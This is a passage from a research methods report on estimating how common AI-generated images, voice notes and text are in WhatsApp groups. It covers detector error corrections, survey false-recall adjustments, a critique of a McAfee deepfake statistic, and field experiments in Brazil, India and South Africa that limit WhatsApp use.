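| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.98 | 0.7% ÷ 0.98 = 0.71% |
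| FLUX.1 | 0.49 | 0.7% ÷ 0.49 = 1.43% |

The same finding could mean twice as many AI images, depending on which generators people in Uttar Pradesh used. The published estimate of 1.1% implies a recall of about 0.64.

The estimate's 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 1.8%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about recall, because with 210,000 images, chance in the random draw would move the 0.7% by only about 0.04 percentage points either way. That figure treats the images as independent. Images from the same group tend to resemble each other, so the true margin from sampling is somewhat larger.

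A hypothetical audit shows why recall is hard to estimate precisely. If reviewers checked 1,000 discarded images and found four that were AI-generated, that would suggest the search missed 0.4% of the sample, but with so few finds the 95% interval would run from 0.16% to 1.02%. Adding the 0.7% already found gives a total of 1.1%, with a range of about 0.9% to 1.7%, which is close to the published interval. If they checked 10,000 images and found 40, the range would narrow to about 1.0% to 1.2%. Enlarging the audit would therefore narrow the range far more than enlarging the original sample.

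False positives are the bigger danger for a team that skips human review. In the test by Blachez and colleagues, the five detectors wrongly labeled real photos AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13%. If a detector with that error rate and a recall of 0.9 screens 10,000 images, 100 of them AI-generated, it flags 90 of those and 1,320 real ones, so only 6% of the flagged images are AI-generated. In a collection where 95% of the items are AI-generated, more than 99% of the items flagged by the same detector would be AI-generated. Precision measured on one collection therefore can't be assumed for another.

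A team could instead use the false-positive rate $f$, the share of real items that the detector wrongly flags, which depends less on how common AI images are:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{R - f}$$

When few of the images are AI-generated, the formula's result is extremely sensitive to errors in $f$. In the example, the detector flags 14.1% of the images. With the correct $f$ of 13.3%, the formula returns the true 1%. If the team assumes $f$ is 12%, it gets 2.7%, and if it assumes 14%, it gets 0.1%. A test on 15 real photos can't measure $f$ nearly that precisely. Checking every flagged image by hand avoids the problem to the extent that reviewers can tell real pictures from AI-generated ones.

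### What the AI images were

Most of the AI images that Chauchard and Garimella found had nothing to do with the election. They classed 67% as "phatic", meaning they served to keep up social contact, and 23% as art or entertainment. About a third of all the AI images were generic greetings or motivational quotes. Only 3.7% were explicitly political and 3.1% partisan, and 84% of the partisan ones favoured the ruling BJP. About 1% were hate speech. Misinformation was rare and mostly consisted of pseudoscientific health claims and idealised pictures of infrastructure.

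If the missed AI images resembled the found ones, about four in every 10,000 images in these groups would be political AI images, and about one in 10,000 would be a hateful AI image. These rates are based on small counts, since 1% of the confirmed images is about 15 images.

The AI images that a search misses probably differ from the ones it finds. Images from the most photorealistic generators were the hardest to detect, and a person who wants to deceive has more reason to use one of those generators than a person making a good-morning card. Suppose a sample contains 950 AI greetings and 50 deceptive AI images, and the search finds 70% of the greetings but only 20% of the deceptive images. It finds 665 greetings and 10 deceptive images, so 1.5% of the AI images appear deceptive, when the true share is 5%. Dividing the total by an average recall would correct the number of AI images but leave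 the 1.5% unchanged. To correct the share, researchers would need a separate recall for each type of content.

Anonymisation makes this worse because the donation tool blurred faces, which hides face swaps. The 1.1% figure is therefore better evidence about generated scenes and religious art than about deepfakes of real people.

The 1.1% also depends on which groups people donated. Religious and Hindu nationalist groups contained about twice as many AI images as the number of such groups would predict. If upper-caste Hindus again donated more groups per person than other donors, as in the earlier pilot, the 1.1% would overstate how often the average resident received an AI image, whereas the missed deepfakes make it too low.

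### Why they spread less

AI images were less likely than other images to get WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. Chauchard and Garimella suggest that people distrust the glossy look of synthetic pictures and forward them less. That may be right, but subject matter could explain much of the gap. In Nemani and Garimella's data from the same state and election, 0.67% of greeting images had the label, compared with 1.43% of political images and 5.67% of violent ones. A collection of mostly greetings would spread less than average even if people didn't care how the images were made. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare AI and ordinary images on the same subject.

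We also can't assume that the AI images the search missed spread as little as the ones it found. If a glossy look puts people off, realistic fakes should spread more.

### Samples of viral messages

Earlier studies by the same researchers looked only at messages that had already gone viral. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined by hand more than 2,000 items marked as forwarded many times, donated by about 400 people in three villages between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were AI-generated. Tech Policy Press's *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections* reports that a later study of 500 users in Uttar Pradesh found AI-generated content in 1% of 1,858 viral messages.

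That 1% is a share of viral messages of every format, while the 1.1% is a share of all images, so the 1% doesn't confirm the earlier figure. It also represents only about 19 messages, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%.

The content was different too. Garimella's few AI items from 2023 included pictures passed off as the new railway station in Ayodhya, an image of Israeli troops in Gaza, and a video of a muscular Hindu monk voicing hatred of Muslims. Hardly any were greetings, as one would expect if greetings rarely go viral. A viral sample will therefore tend to underestimate how common AI images are and overestimate the share of them that are political or deceptive. But it takes less work to find the items that reach the most people this way, and a small team can check every one by hand.

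### Counts that start from suspicion

Lupa's VigIA project produced a much larger count, classing 554 of 920 AI items from Brazil's 2026 election as deepfakes, but it did not estimate prevalence. Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, reports that between 16 August and 28 September the project's researchers logged 1,941 political items that looked suspicious. By the time of the report, they had analysed 972 of these, using three detection tools from the University of Campinas and then their own judgement, and confirmed AI in 920.

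The researchers picked items that looked suspicious, so 95% of the analysed items were AI-generated. Nobody counted the ordinary election posts they passed over. If Brazilians posted 100,000 election images and videos in those six weeks, 920 items would be about 1% of the total. If they posted 10 million, 920 would be about 0.01%.

The AI-generated share also depends on who selects the sample. India's helpline for suspected AI content relied on the public to flag items, and its head said that most of what people flagged in 2024 had been manipulated by simple methods without AI, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Tech Policy Press reports that Google's Project Shakti, which fact-checked content during the same election, found that 2% of the stories it reviewed involved AI. The 95% and 2% figures come from different countries and years,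 but selection could produce a gap that large even within one country at one time.

The VigIA count provides very little information about closed messaging groups. In its first wave, from 16 to 26 August, the project collected 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) lists 202 cases for Facebook and 62 for Instagram, which leaves at most 50 for all other networks and messaging apps combined.

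By 24 October the count had reached 1,423, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The 503 extra items could all have come from the project's backlog rather than from a surge in posting before the runoff. At the end of September the project still had 969 logged items to analyse, and at the earlier rate of confirmation, about 917 of them would have been confirmed as AI-generated.

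VigIA is more useful for describing how campaigns and voters used AI. Of the 920 items, 45% promoted a candidate, about a quarter attacked someone, and a similar share was humour or satire. Candidates and parties posted only 29 of the 554 deepfakes. The project defines a deepfake as content in which a real person appears to say or do something that didn't happen. This can include satire, so the 554 deepfakes did not necessarily deceive anyone. Only 40% of the AI items had the disclosure that Brazilian election rules require, so a study that searched for disclosure labels would have missed the other 60%.

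### New generators and old detectors

Recall tends to fall as image generators improve. A general-purpose model such as Gemma probably relies largely on visible signs like waxy skin, garbled lettering or an overly polished finish, and each new generation of image software produces fewer of them. The human reviewers and auditors rely on many of the same signs, so these later stages can't catch every image the model misses.

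A drop in recall can hide growth completely. Suppose the true share of AI images doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% while recall halved from 0.64 to 0.32. The search would still find 0.7%, and a team that reused the old correction would report no change. There are good reasons to expect growth since 2024. Chauchard and Garimella partly attribute the low share to the effort and cost of using AI, and both have fallen. Agência Brasil reported that AI-made fakes in Brazil quadrupled in one year.

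Detection models have also improved, but chatbots have done poorly in recent tests. In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten real photos by photojournalists, and none correctly identified where the photos had come from (RNZ, 2025). Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested the somewhat different and harder task of spotting AI-generated content. It generated fake election images, video and audio and asked chatbots whether they were authentic. Most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). A later round of tests on images had the same result. A model with a carefully tested prompt may perform differently from a chatbot answering a casual question, but a team that uses such a model as its second stage should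 measure that stage's recall rather than assume it is high.

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant test images. The team generates pictures with locally popular tools, sends them through WhatsApp so that they lose the same detail as real messages, mixes them into the sample, and counts how many make it through every stage. Repeating this for each new round of collection would at least separate a change in prevalence from a change in recall. The test can't cover images from generators the team doesn't know about.

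### Lost provenance marks

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if provenance marks survived. Some generators attach a signed record of how the file was made, and some add a visible or hidden watermark to the picture itself. A screenshot doesn't include the attached record, and messaging apps typically discard such data when they compress a photo. Visible watermarks can be cropped out, as Blachez and colleagues did with Gemini's, and Ahmed found in October 2026 that Gemini no longer added one.

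Hidden watermarks are more promising because they can survive some compression, but reading them usually requires the company's own detector. California and the EU introduced rules in August 2026 that require AI companies to offer detectors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on a test of 13 providers that month, run with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Among the others, only one detector recognised all the images from its own company's generator.

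Even perfect company detectors would miss some AI-generated items, because people can run generators such as Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 on their own computers and leave out the watermark. The absence of a watermark is therefore almost no evidence that an item was made without AI, although the presence of one is good evidence that AI was used.

### Edited footage and voice notes

Real footage with a small AI edit is hard to detect because most of the file is authentic. In the test by Blachez and colleagues, the detector AI or Not caught all 15 heavily edited photos, while Sightengine caught five. But Sightengine cleared every real photo, and AI or Not wrongly flagged one. ScamAI wrongly flagged six of 15 real photos and missed three of the heavily edited ones.

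Using several detectors is of limited help because they often disagree. At least one of the five disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 images. A team will miss many fakes if it requires all five to flag an image, and will mislabel many real photos if it accepts a single flag. Detectors are probably less accurate on images from group chats than they were in this test, since resizing and compression can make real images look AI-generated, according to the head of ZeroGPT, one of the five detector companies.

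A false positive can also do harm outside the study. When Israel's prime minister posted a video from a café to counter rumours of his death, the detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the rating as proof that he had been killed. The video was real, though a light edit seems to have blurred the background.

Voice notes give a detector even less to examine. It looks for small irregularities in the sound, but compression discards some of that detail before the file reaches the recipient, and a note may last only a few seconds. If a dubbed video has real pictures and a cloned voice, a detector that looks only at frames will find nothing wrong, so researchers should test the soundtrack separately.

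There seems to be no estimate of the AI-generated share of voice notes in private groups comparable to the one for images.

### AI-written text

AI-generated content is hardest to identify in text. Garimella's hand-coded study found no AI-written messages, and the paper gives two possible explanations, either that Hindi text generators were still immature in 2023 or that people can't recognise AI text. If the second is correct, the zero count can't be used to estimate how much of the sample was AI-written.

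Many automatic text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the theory that AI text is more predictable than human writing. How well this works depends heavily on which AI wrote the text. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), a basic detector of this kind scored about 93 out of 100 on text from the model ChatGLM but only 12 on text from Claude. The paper's recalibration method raised the scores to 97 and 42, which still leaves a wide gap.

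*DetectAnyLLM* (2025) reports that several standard detectors were about 50% accurate on text from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, no better than guessing. One of them, the classifier RoBERTa-Base, caught less than 3% of the AI text when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of human text. No correction formula can fix a detector like that. In a sample with no AI-written messages, it would flag 5% of them. If 20% were AI-written, it would flag about 4.5%, so the count would fall as AI text became more common.

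A typical group message is only a sentence or two long, so any statistical method has very few words to average over. Copying, translation and small corrections by the sender make AI-generated text even harder to detect.

Researchers may do better by comparing messages than by examining each one alone. If 200 differently worded versions of the same claim appear in unconnected groups within an hour, someone may well be using AI to vary the text. But people also rephrase rumours by hand, and a campaign can give its volunteers talking points, so the pattern is better evidence of coordination than of AI. Comparing messages also won't detect an AI-written message that somebody posts once in a family group.

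## Asking users what they have seen

A file on a donor's phone shows that an item arrived, but not that anyone looked at it. Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they saw an item, who sent it, whether they trusted the sender and whether they discussed it with anyone. Surveys also reach many people who would never hand over their messages, and they don't expose the rest of the group.

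Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that attention is the main bottleneck for AI-made misinformation, because an item that nobody sees can't have an effect. Surveys are much worse at measuring effects than at measuring exposure. Simon and Altay note that studies find much larger effects when they ask people to rate how persuasive a message is than when they measure whether attitudes changed, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. A survey can therefore help estimate $N$ and $k$ in the harm equation, but $e$ should come from experiments.

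### General questions and specific items

The easiest approach is to ask a general question. The questionnaire in *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* asks how often people have received false or misleading messages on WhatsApp, how they knew, and what they did to check. This covers every topic at once, but people can report only the falsehoods they noticed, so someone who believed every false message would answer "never".

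Showing people a specific item avoids this, because they don't need to know that it is false. *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (2021) presented claims about COVID-19 and asked whether respondents had seen or heard each one in the last month. Respondents could answer yes, partly, no or "I don't remember". "Partly" is useful for group chats, where a member may have heard only a relative's summary. The survey also asked how believable each claim seemed and whether respondents had seen an official source confirm or deny it.

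A questionnaire can ask about only a few pieces of content, and researchers have to find them first, for instance through a tipline. They also need to ask where the person saw each one, since the same rumour may have been on television. For a cloned voice, it seems best to play the recording, because a written description could also fit a genuine speech or a news report about the fake.

### Invented items and false recall

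Some people say they remember items that never existed. They may be guessing, confusing the item with a similar one, or reluctant to admit they missed something. Researchers can measure how often this happens by mixing invented items with the real ones.

Suppose 30% of respondents recall a real rumour and 18% recall an invented one. It is tempting to subtract and conclude that 12% saw the real rumour, but that is too low. Let $E$ be the share of people who saw it, $h$ the share of those people who say they remember it, and $f$ the share of everyone else who wrongly say they do. The share who say yes is then $r = Eh + (1 - E)f$, which gives

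$$E = \frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

This is the same correction as for a detector with false positives. The survey supplies $r = 30\%$ and, from the invented item, $f = 18\%$. It doesn't supply $h$, which makes a big difference:

| Share of viewers who remember the rumour | Estimated share of people who saw it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 ÷ 82 = 15% |
| 60% | 12 ÷ 42 = 29% |
| 40% | 12 ÷ 22 = 55% |

The safest conclusion is that at least about 15% saw the rumour. This assumes that people who saw neither item were equally likely to say they had seen each one. If the real rumour was more plausible, and 25% of the people who never saw it would say they had, the estimate that assumes 60% of those who saw it remember it drops from 29% to 14%. A study should therefore use several invented items that match the real ones in topic and plausibility. This is difficult for deepfakes of famous politicians, because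 something very similar to the invented item may have circulated.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With a separate sample of 1,000 people for each item, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about four points either way.

The survey also can't identify which individuals saw the rumour. If 60% of people who saw it remember it, 17 of the 30 points come from people who saw it and 13 from people who didn't, so comparing the beliefs of people who do and don't recall a rumour is a poor way to measure persuasion. A team could estimate $h$ by sending volunteers a harmless message and asking about it a month later. It should also tell respondents at the end which items it invented, because they may otherwise believe those items and spread them.

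False recall is less of a problem in a randomised experiment. A trial in Brazil used recall of rumours as an outcome. If both groups misremember equally often, false recall shrinks the difference between them but can't create one. Researchers have to be more careful when they use recall to divide participants into subgroups. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) reports a trial in Pakistan that reached 89.3% of its participants by phone 15 months after the training and asked them about COVID-19 news. Before separately analysing the participants who recalled an item, the researchers checked that the training had not changed how many people recalled it.

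### Recall periods, diaries and sensitive questions

When people are asked about a long period, they forget some items and wrongly include others they saw before it began. The *Brazil* page of the Reuters Institute, Oxford University's journalism research centre, describes a survey of which news brands people used in the last week. The institute warns that even over this short period, the results depend on recall and aren't the same as audience measurement.

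A diary shortens the recall period to a day. Participants note each evening what they saw, who sent it and whether they discussed it, so the researcher can also count repeated exposures. But keeping a diary may make people read their messages more closely than usual, and those who keep it up for two weeks are probably more conscientious than average.

Interviewing the same people several times shows who changed, while interviewing a new sample each time shows only that the total changed. Some participants drop out, though, and being asked about deepfakes in one round may make people notice more of them before the next. Not every survey called a "panel" interviews people repeatedly. *Information Integrity 2025* (2026), from the Brazilian internet statistics centre Cetic.br, is an "ICT Panel" survey because it recruited respondents from a market research company's pool of volunteers. Its figures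 come from a single round of interviews, so they can't show change over time.

People may also give the respectable answer instead of the true one. In the Cetic.br survey, 83% said they check information at least sometimes, which may well be too high. For more embarrassing behavior, researchers can use a list experiment. Half the respondents get four harmless statements, such as "I muted a group last month", and say how many are true of them, but not which. The other half get the same four plus "I forwarded a message that I suspected was false". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% forwarded such a message.

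This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 2,000 respondents and typical variation in the answers, the 20% estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, compared with about two for a direct question. A list experiment is worth using only if many people would lie when asked directly.

### The 75% of Indians who saw a deepfake

*Indian Voters Inundated with Deepfakes During the Largest Democratic Exercise*, an article by Kohlman on the website of the company Blackbird.AI, states that more than 75% of Indians were exposed to political deepfakes during the 2024 general election. The figure comes from a survey for McAfee, a security company that was developing deepfake detection products, but the survey did not find this.

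The polling firm MSI-ACI interviewed more than 1,000 consumers in each of seven countries in January and February 2024, according to Carufel of the trade site Bulldog Reporter. Voting in India began on 19 April, so the survey can't have measured exposure during the election. Digital Terminal's *McAfee Research Reveals 1 in 4 Indians Encounter Political Deepfakes* gives the original result, that 75% of Indian respondents said they had seen "deepfake content" in the past 12 months. That content could be about anything, including celebrities and scams.

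Others repeated the number with varying care. Firstpost's headline, *Over 75% of Indians exposed to deepfake videos*, changed "content" to "videos". KPMG's *Deepfake* (2024) stayed close to the original wording but cited a newspaper article instead of the survey. Kohlman's version added references to politics and the election.

McAfee did publish a figure for political deepfakes, but it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Digital Terminal first reports that 22% of Indians had recently come across a political deepfake that they later discovered was fake. Its detailed results, however, give the 22% as a share of people who had encountered or fallen victim to a deepfake scam. Since 38% had encountered such a scam and 18% had been victims, that group made up between 38% and 56% of respondents, depending on the overlap. The political figure would then be only 8% to 12% of all Indian respondents.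 This lower reading is probably right, because SecurityInfoWatch's *McAfee study reveals concerns about the impact of AI-generated deepfakes* gives the equivalent American figure, 23%, as a share of the same subgroup.

The errors can also spread into records of harm. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Widespread Misinformation and Financial Harm in India and Globally*, an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, says that 18% in India "suffered financial losses". The release says that 18% had been victims of a deepfake scam, but not that all of them had lost money.

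The original 75% can still be consistent with Chauchard and Garimella's estimate that about 1.1% of images in donated Uttar Pradesh groups were AI-generated. Their figure is a share of images, whereas McAfee's is a share of people over a whole year. Someone who sees ten group images a day sees 3,650 in a year, and about 40 of those would be AI-generated. Even political AI images, at roughly four in 10,000, would reach most such people:

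$$1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{3650} \approx 77\%$$

The closeness to 75% is a coincidence, and the true figure would be lower because AI images cluster in certain groups.

The two studies also measured different things. McAfee's question wasn't limited to WhatsApp, so a person who saw a television report about a faked cricketer could truthfully say yes. The Uttar Pradesh estimate left out video, and most of the AI images it found were greetings and art, which few people would call deepfakes.

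People are also bad at recognising AI content. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photos from Midjourney images and were right 54% of the time. The images were deliberately difficult, so people may do better with those in an average group chat. Sound can be harder still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

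As with software detectors, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when AI content is rare. At 54% accuracy, someone judging 1,000 images, 11 of them AI-generated, would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag about 455. People don't examine every picture in a family chat this way, but even occasional suspicion could produce many false reports over a year. The 75% figure is therefore best read as the share of Indian respondents who believed they had seen a deepfake somewhere.

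Cetic.br found that 41% of Brazilian internet users reported daily contact with deepfakes in 2025. Cetic.br warns in its report that this figure measures recognition and shouldn't be treated as a measure of circulation. Among people aged 60 or over, 16% reported contact several times a day, compared with 22% overall. Older people may receive fewer deepfakes or notice fewer of them, but the survey doesn't show which.

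### Messaging apps as a source of news

Surveys are more dependable for habits people can recognise, such as getting news from an app. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) is based on about 97,500 respondents in 48 markets. In the 12 markets it has tracked longest, the use of WhatsApp for news has grown steadily since 2014. In India, 56% of respondents get news on WhatsApp, according to The News Minute's *India gets 58% news from YouTube, 56% on WhatsApp*. The survey is online and slightly over-represents heavy internet users.

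Worry about false news is also widespread, averaging 62%, up four points in a year. Brazil was the only market where it fell, by three points. But this figure measures concern, which news coverage could raise even if people saw fewer false claims.

The wording of a question can greatly change how important WhatsApp appears. In the Cetic.br survey of 5,250 Brazilian internet users, 60% said they received, saw or looked for information through messaging apps every day. But in a survey that the non-profit InternetLab (2025) cites, only 22% of Brazilians named WhatsApp among the platforms they use to get informed or look for news. The samples differ, and WhatsApp isn't the only messaging app, but much of the gap probably comes from the word "received", because people get news in family groups even though they don't go there for it. The broader question is better for estimating exposure to forwarded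 content.

Politics has become less common in those family groups. *Menos política em app de mensagem* (Corrêa and Bomfim, 2025) reports on InternetLab's survey of 3,113 people in late 2024. News about politics and government appeared in 34% of family groups in 2021 and 27% in 2024. The article describes the 27% as a share of messages, but a survey can't count messages, so both figures presumably reflect what respondents said about their groups. Discussion of social issues such as racism and deforestation fell from 35% to 23%.

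About half of users avoid politics in these groups, and 52% say they increasingly watch what they say in general. Political content still arrives, and 57% are bothered when they receive it without asking for it. A political fake posted in such a group may therefore reach people who disagree with it but won't say so.

### Why people forward, check or stay quiet

Interviews can explain these percentages, and researchers often conduct them before writing the questionnaire. For its first study of messaging apps, InternetLab held seven online discussion groups in late 2020, each with seven or eight WhatsApp users, divided by age and type of area. *Vetores e implicações da desordem informacional na América Latina* (2025), a later InternetLab project, held six discussion groups and 13 in-depth interviews, then surveyed 6,065 people. Interviewing first lets researchers word questions as users would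 and offer the answers users give.

Users in the study that Corrêa and Bomfim describe said they were tired of the constant messages and were leaving groups or keeping only essential ones, such as those for school or exercise. One did not want just any information reaching her. If many people cut back on groups like this, a count of the groups an item has reached will increasingly overstate how many people see it.

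Trust in the sender seems to matter a lot. Cetic.br asked people to say in their own words what makes them trust information online, and 38% mentioned the source, outlet or sender. Another 23% mentioned checking it elsewhere, though for some this meant looking at the comments or the number of likes. Among those who don't always check, 21% said they skip checking when the item comes from someone they trust. Respondents were also less likely to distrust friends and family on social media (39%) than traditional news outlets (48%). An experiment that shows a fake without a familiar sender may therefore underestimate its effect in a family group.

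People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can judge an item. Cetic.br asked respondents to classify claims as true or false, and their scores did not correlate with their confidence in their ability to spot false information.

Corrections appear common in surveys but rare in chats. In the Cetic.br data, 43% said they had told someone that information the person had shared was false, misleading or exaggerated, and 35% said someone had told them so. Garimella and colleagues found almost no corrections in donated groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. These findings can both be true because someone who ignored a hundred false items and challenged one still counts towards the 43%. People may also correct a relative in person or in a private message, which wouldn't appear in the group's messages.

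Brazilians with a university education were more likely to have corrected someone than those with only primary education (48% versus 38%) and less likely to have been corrected (35% versus 46%). Between 26% and 34% of respondents agreed with each of six statements expressing disengagement, including that checking is useless because it won't change other people's opinions.

Interviewees may still give neater reasons than they had at the time, and few will admit to forwarding a fake because it made a rival look bad. An ethnographer who spends months in a group with its members' consent can see who posts an item and who ignores it, then ask them about it while they still remember. This method is far too slow to produce percentages, but it can show whether members stay silent after a fake because they believe it, are bored or want to keep the peace.

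## Field experiments on messaging app users

A survey can't show that false rumours on WhatsApp persuaded anyone, even if it finds that people who receive more of them also believe more of them. Users choose their groups, and someone who already thinks badly of a candidate is more likely to join a group that spreads rumours about that candidate.

Suppose a town has 500 supporters of one party and 500 other residents. A rumour about the rival party circulates in groups that include 400 of the supporters and 100 of the others. In a survey, half of the supporters and a tenth of the others say they believe the rumour, whether or not they had seen it before. Among the 500 group members, 210 believe it (42%), compared with 90 of the 500 people outside the groups (18%). The gap is 24 percentage points, even though the rumour changed nobody's mind.

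Following the same people over time reduces this problem. Garrett did this in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026), using two large panels of Americans and records of their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This method controls for lasting differences between people, such as party loyalty, but not for things that change at the same time, such as an election campaign that makes someone both read more and doubt more. Researchers also have no comparable records of what people read inside WhatsApp.

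An experiment randomly assigns what each user receives. The groups therefore start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a clear difference between them at the end is probably due to the treatment. Researchers only need users who agree to change what reaches their phones and to answer a survey afterwards. They don't need WhatsApp's cooperation, and they don't have to read any messages.

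Most field experiments on messaging app users take content away from them. Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* that it is hard to test an app's effects by giving it to people when most already have it.

### Three weeks without images, video or audio

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran a trial of this kind in the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an earlier presentation, *WhatsApp increases users’ exposure to false rumors* (2023), they explain why they didn't ask people to give up WhatsApp entirely. Brazilians use it to talk to relatives, do business and pay bills, so the cost would have been too high, and results from the few people willing to do it might not apply to anyone else. (Other researchers were prepared to try. UBC's *WhatsApp with India?* describes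 a plan to pay people in West Bengal to delete the app for two months before an election.)

Ventura and colleagues limited some WhatsApp users' exposure to images, audio and video, the formats that carry most viral content. Participants in the treatment group turned on a setting, meant for saving mobile data, that stops these files from downloading until the user taps on them. They agreed not to tap for three weeks, but could still read and send text.

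The slides for *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) give the details:

1. **Recruitment.** Facebook advertisements aimed at Brazilian adults started on 8 September and brought in 1,947 people.
2. **Screening.** The team kept people who were willing to take part, used WhatsApp for more than five minutes a day, and used it only on a phone. The last rule presumably stopped participants from watching the same videos on a computer. The team also excluded anyone who had rushed through the recruitment survey in under two minutes.
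3. **Assignment.** The team invited 1,135 people, of whom 773 enrolled. From 15 September, the treatment group gave up multimedia for three weeks and the control group for three days.
4. **Compliance checks.** Participants uploaded a screenshot of WhatsApp's storage information every week and again with the final survey. Controls could go back to normal after the first check.
5. **Final survey.** The treatment ended three days after voting day, and 732 people completed the survey, a loss of 5.3% of those enrolled.

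Giving the control group a three-day task slightly weakens the contrast between the groups, but it probably kept them comparable. People unwilling to miss any videos would drop out of either group in the first few days. If the control group had had no task, such people would have dropped out of only the treatment group.

The final survey showed eight headlines, four true and four rumours that fact-checkers had debunked during the month. One rumour was that ballots marked only for president would not count. Participants said whether they had seen each headline before and whether they thought it was true.

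The treatment reduced recall of false rumours by 0.38 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.52, calculated only from the sample size and assuming two equal groups. If the number of rumours a person recalls has a standard deviation of about one, treated people recalled on average 0.38 fewer of the four rumours, a drop of roughly 10 percentage points per rumour. Recall of true news also fell, but by much less.

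Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have denied seeing a rumour because they assumed they couldn't have. The drop was smaller for true headlines, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation, since the same people would probably have denied seeing those too.

Ventura and colleagues found no significant average effect on belief accuracy (how well people judged which headlines were true), well-being or polarisation. They measured polarisation by how warmly people felt towards the other candidate's voters, how willing they were to deal with them, their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, and where they placed the two main candidates politically. For an outcome with an estimated effect of exactly zero, the same rough calculation gives an interval from −0.14 to +0.14 standard deviations.

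The average may hide opposite effects. People who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while people who had rarely received any became significantly worse. If this difference is real, it would matter a lot for harm estimates, because heavy users account for much of the exposure. But *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura 2024) lists it among the analyses that the team had not registered in advance, and a trial of 732 people gives imprecise results for subgroups. It seems best to treat the difference as a hypothesis for a larger trial.

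### Four weeks in three countries

Majumdar and colleagues repeated the design in 2024, before general elections in India and South Africa and local elections in Brazil. Some participants gave up multimedia for four weeks, and others limited WhatsApp to ten minutes a day, though two sets of slides from 2025 give the limit as five minutes. Each treatment had its own control group, which followed the same rule for three days. Ventura and Tucker (2025) report in *Deactivation Experiments* that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 remained in the final sample (653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil).

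According to the abstract of the preprint *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, the treatments significantly reduced exposure to misinformation and uncivil political discussion. Participants also kept up less well with political news, and their political attitudes did not shift. According to the slides, their judgements of which headlines were true did not change either. The main results of the 2022 trial therefore held in three countries, with a longer treatment and three times as many people.

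Ventura reported early results in October 2024 in which the effects on polarisation were mostly null "except for identity-based prejudice in India". With two treatments, three countries and several measures of polarisation, chance alone could easily produce one such result. The preprint's abstract does not mention this exception.

Unlike in 2022, participants reported better well-being, especially those who replaced WhatsApp with offline activities. The larger sample, the stronger treatments or the payments could explain the difference. Everyone could earn $15 for completing surveys and uploading screenshots, and people in the treatment groups received another $45 if they followed the rules. If the control groups had no equivalent bonus, the extra money may have caused some of the improvement.

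### Trials that add messages

In *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, Carney (2023) increased WhatsApp users' exposure to political messages before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, India. He recruited 3,056 users through Facebook advertisements and offered each a link to a local group run by one of the two main parties, chosen at random. About half of those who reached the link clicked it. He then randomly assigned them to the party's real group, a copy with only the party officials' posts, or no group. A program made the copies by forwarding the officials' posts to new groups where members could not post. About four weeks later, 83% completed a final survey.

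Joining a real group had some effect on both knowledge and preferences. Scores on a quiz of true and false headlines rose by 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.31), mostly because members became more confident in true headlines about the party whose group they had joined. Their belief in false headlines did not change significantly. Among people who started out roughly neutral between the parties, the rating of the assigned party rose by 0.20 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.36). Ratings barely changed among people who already preferred one party.

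The groups with only official posts had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. The real groups averaged 113 posts a day, only seven of them from party officials, and members were more likely to view any given message. Conversation among members therefore seems to matter a great deal, although Carney notes that he can't separate its effect from the effects of the sender's identity or of being able to post.

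In a study of longer exposure, *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2024) worked with the organisation Africa Check to send South Africans three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Participants received either a one-sentence text summary of each with a link, a podcast of six to eight minutes, a shorter podcast, or a long podcast whose presenters expressed sympathy for people who fall for rumours. Some participants could earn money in quizzes about the fact-checks, and others in quizzes on unrelated subjects.

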